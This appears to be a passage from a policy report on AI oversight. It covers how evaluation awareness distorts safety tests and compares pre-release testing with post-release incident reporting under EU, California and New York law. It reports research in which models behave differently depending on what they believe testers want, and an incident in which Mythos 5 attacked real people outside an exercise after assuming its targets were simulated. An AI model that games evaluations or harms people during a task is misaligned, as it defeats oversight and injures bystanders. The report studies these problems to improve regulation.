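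When Anthropic audited Mythos 5.2, it linked the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice the model made in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gave almost no indication of whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much. Without that information, a regulator cannot correct the test score for the effect of the model's awareness.

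Models don't always behave better in tests than in use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real work for OpenAI. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's objective raised its score substantially, and telling it a wrong objective lowered its score. On this evidence, a model's behavior in a test depends more on what it believes the tester wants than on whether it knows it is being tested.

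A model can also do real damage because it treats its situation as a test. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that real people would suffer. The researchers advise testers to treat bad behaviour as evidence of a fault even when the model seemed to treat everything as simulated.

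Developers can at least report how often a model's output suggests it is being tested, both in tests and in ordinary use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does this for the model Beam and finds similar rates, except in tests where someone tries to get round the model's safeguards. Building tests from real conversations also helps. In OpenAI's simulations, all three measures of test awareness stayed within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real traffic. But these measurements only cover awareness that appears in a model's written output or that another model can detect, and a model could recognise a test without showing either sign.

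### Reports from systems in use

Because tests can mislead in these ways, regulators also need to know what happens after release. Several laws now require companies to report serious incidents.

| Scheme | What a company must report | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights law | Market surveillance authority where it happened | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure |
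| EU, most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents and possible corrective measures | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents, such as injury from loss of control of a frontier model | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours to a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
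| New York, RAISE Act | Qualifying safety incidents at large frontier developers | The state | 72 hours after identifying the incident |

The New York terms come from Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the law firm wrote before the agreed amendments became final. A developer that fails to report or makes a false statement can face a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will assess large developers.

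The OECD published a common format for incident reports in 2025. It has 29 items, seven of them mandatory, but nobody is required to file a report. A common format makes incidents easier to compare. If a hospital in Spain and another in Canada record the same system and the same kind of harm in the same way, people can see that the two cases are connected. The OECD also runs a monitor that collects incidents from news reports, so it covers only those that journalists have noticed.

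There is little evidence so far of how well these schemes work. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and California does not have to publish its first anonymised summary until then. The EU's rules for high-risk uses, such as decisions about benefits, start in December 2027. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues considered it uncertain how useful the new reporting rules would be in practice.

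Incident reporting has some foreseeable weaknesses. The New York deadline starts when a developer identifies an incident, so a developer that looks less carefully will have less to report. A count of reports is also hard to interpret without knowing how many people use the system, and a rising count may only mean that a company has become more honest.

Incident reports work better for sudden, visible harm than for the harm in the benefits example, which shows up only when someone compares many cases. Complaints could even suggest the opposite of the real pattern. The system wrongly flagged 380 majority applicants and 285 minority applicants. If 10% of the first group complained but only 4% of the second, because fewer of them knew how, the agency would receive 38 complaints from the majority and 11 from the minority. It would have to keep investigating a random sample of decisions to find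 the real pattern.

### Testing before release or watching afterwards?

The case for testing first is strongest when the harm is irreversible. A report within 72 hours cannot help people already killed by a nerve agent, and a developer that has published a model's weights cannot recall every copy. In these cases even an imperfect test is more useful than a prompt report. A test can still reveal a dangerous ability when the model detects that it is being tested, provided the model performs to its full ability.

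Monitoring a system in use can reveal faults that tests miss. Users put far more questions to a chatbot than any tester can, so they run into rarer faults. Even in OpenAI's large simulations, a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million. Users also find faults for which nobody has written a test. The browser-as-calculator trick, for example, was new with GPT-5.1, and OpenAI's researchers showed only in hindsight that their simulation would have found it before release.

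A regulator could use each method to correct the other. Developers would state before release how often they expect each known fault to occur, and publish the measured rate some months later. A developer whose forecasts were repeatedly too low would have to test more thoroughly or release its next model to fewer people at first. Faults that users reported would become new test questions, which the regulator would keep hidden so that they did not end up in training data. Developers would still supply both the forecasts and the measured rates, so the regulator would need to get some of the system's conversations or decisions from another source.
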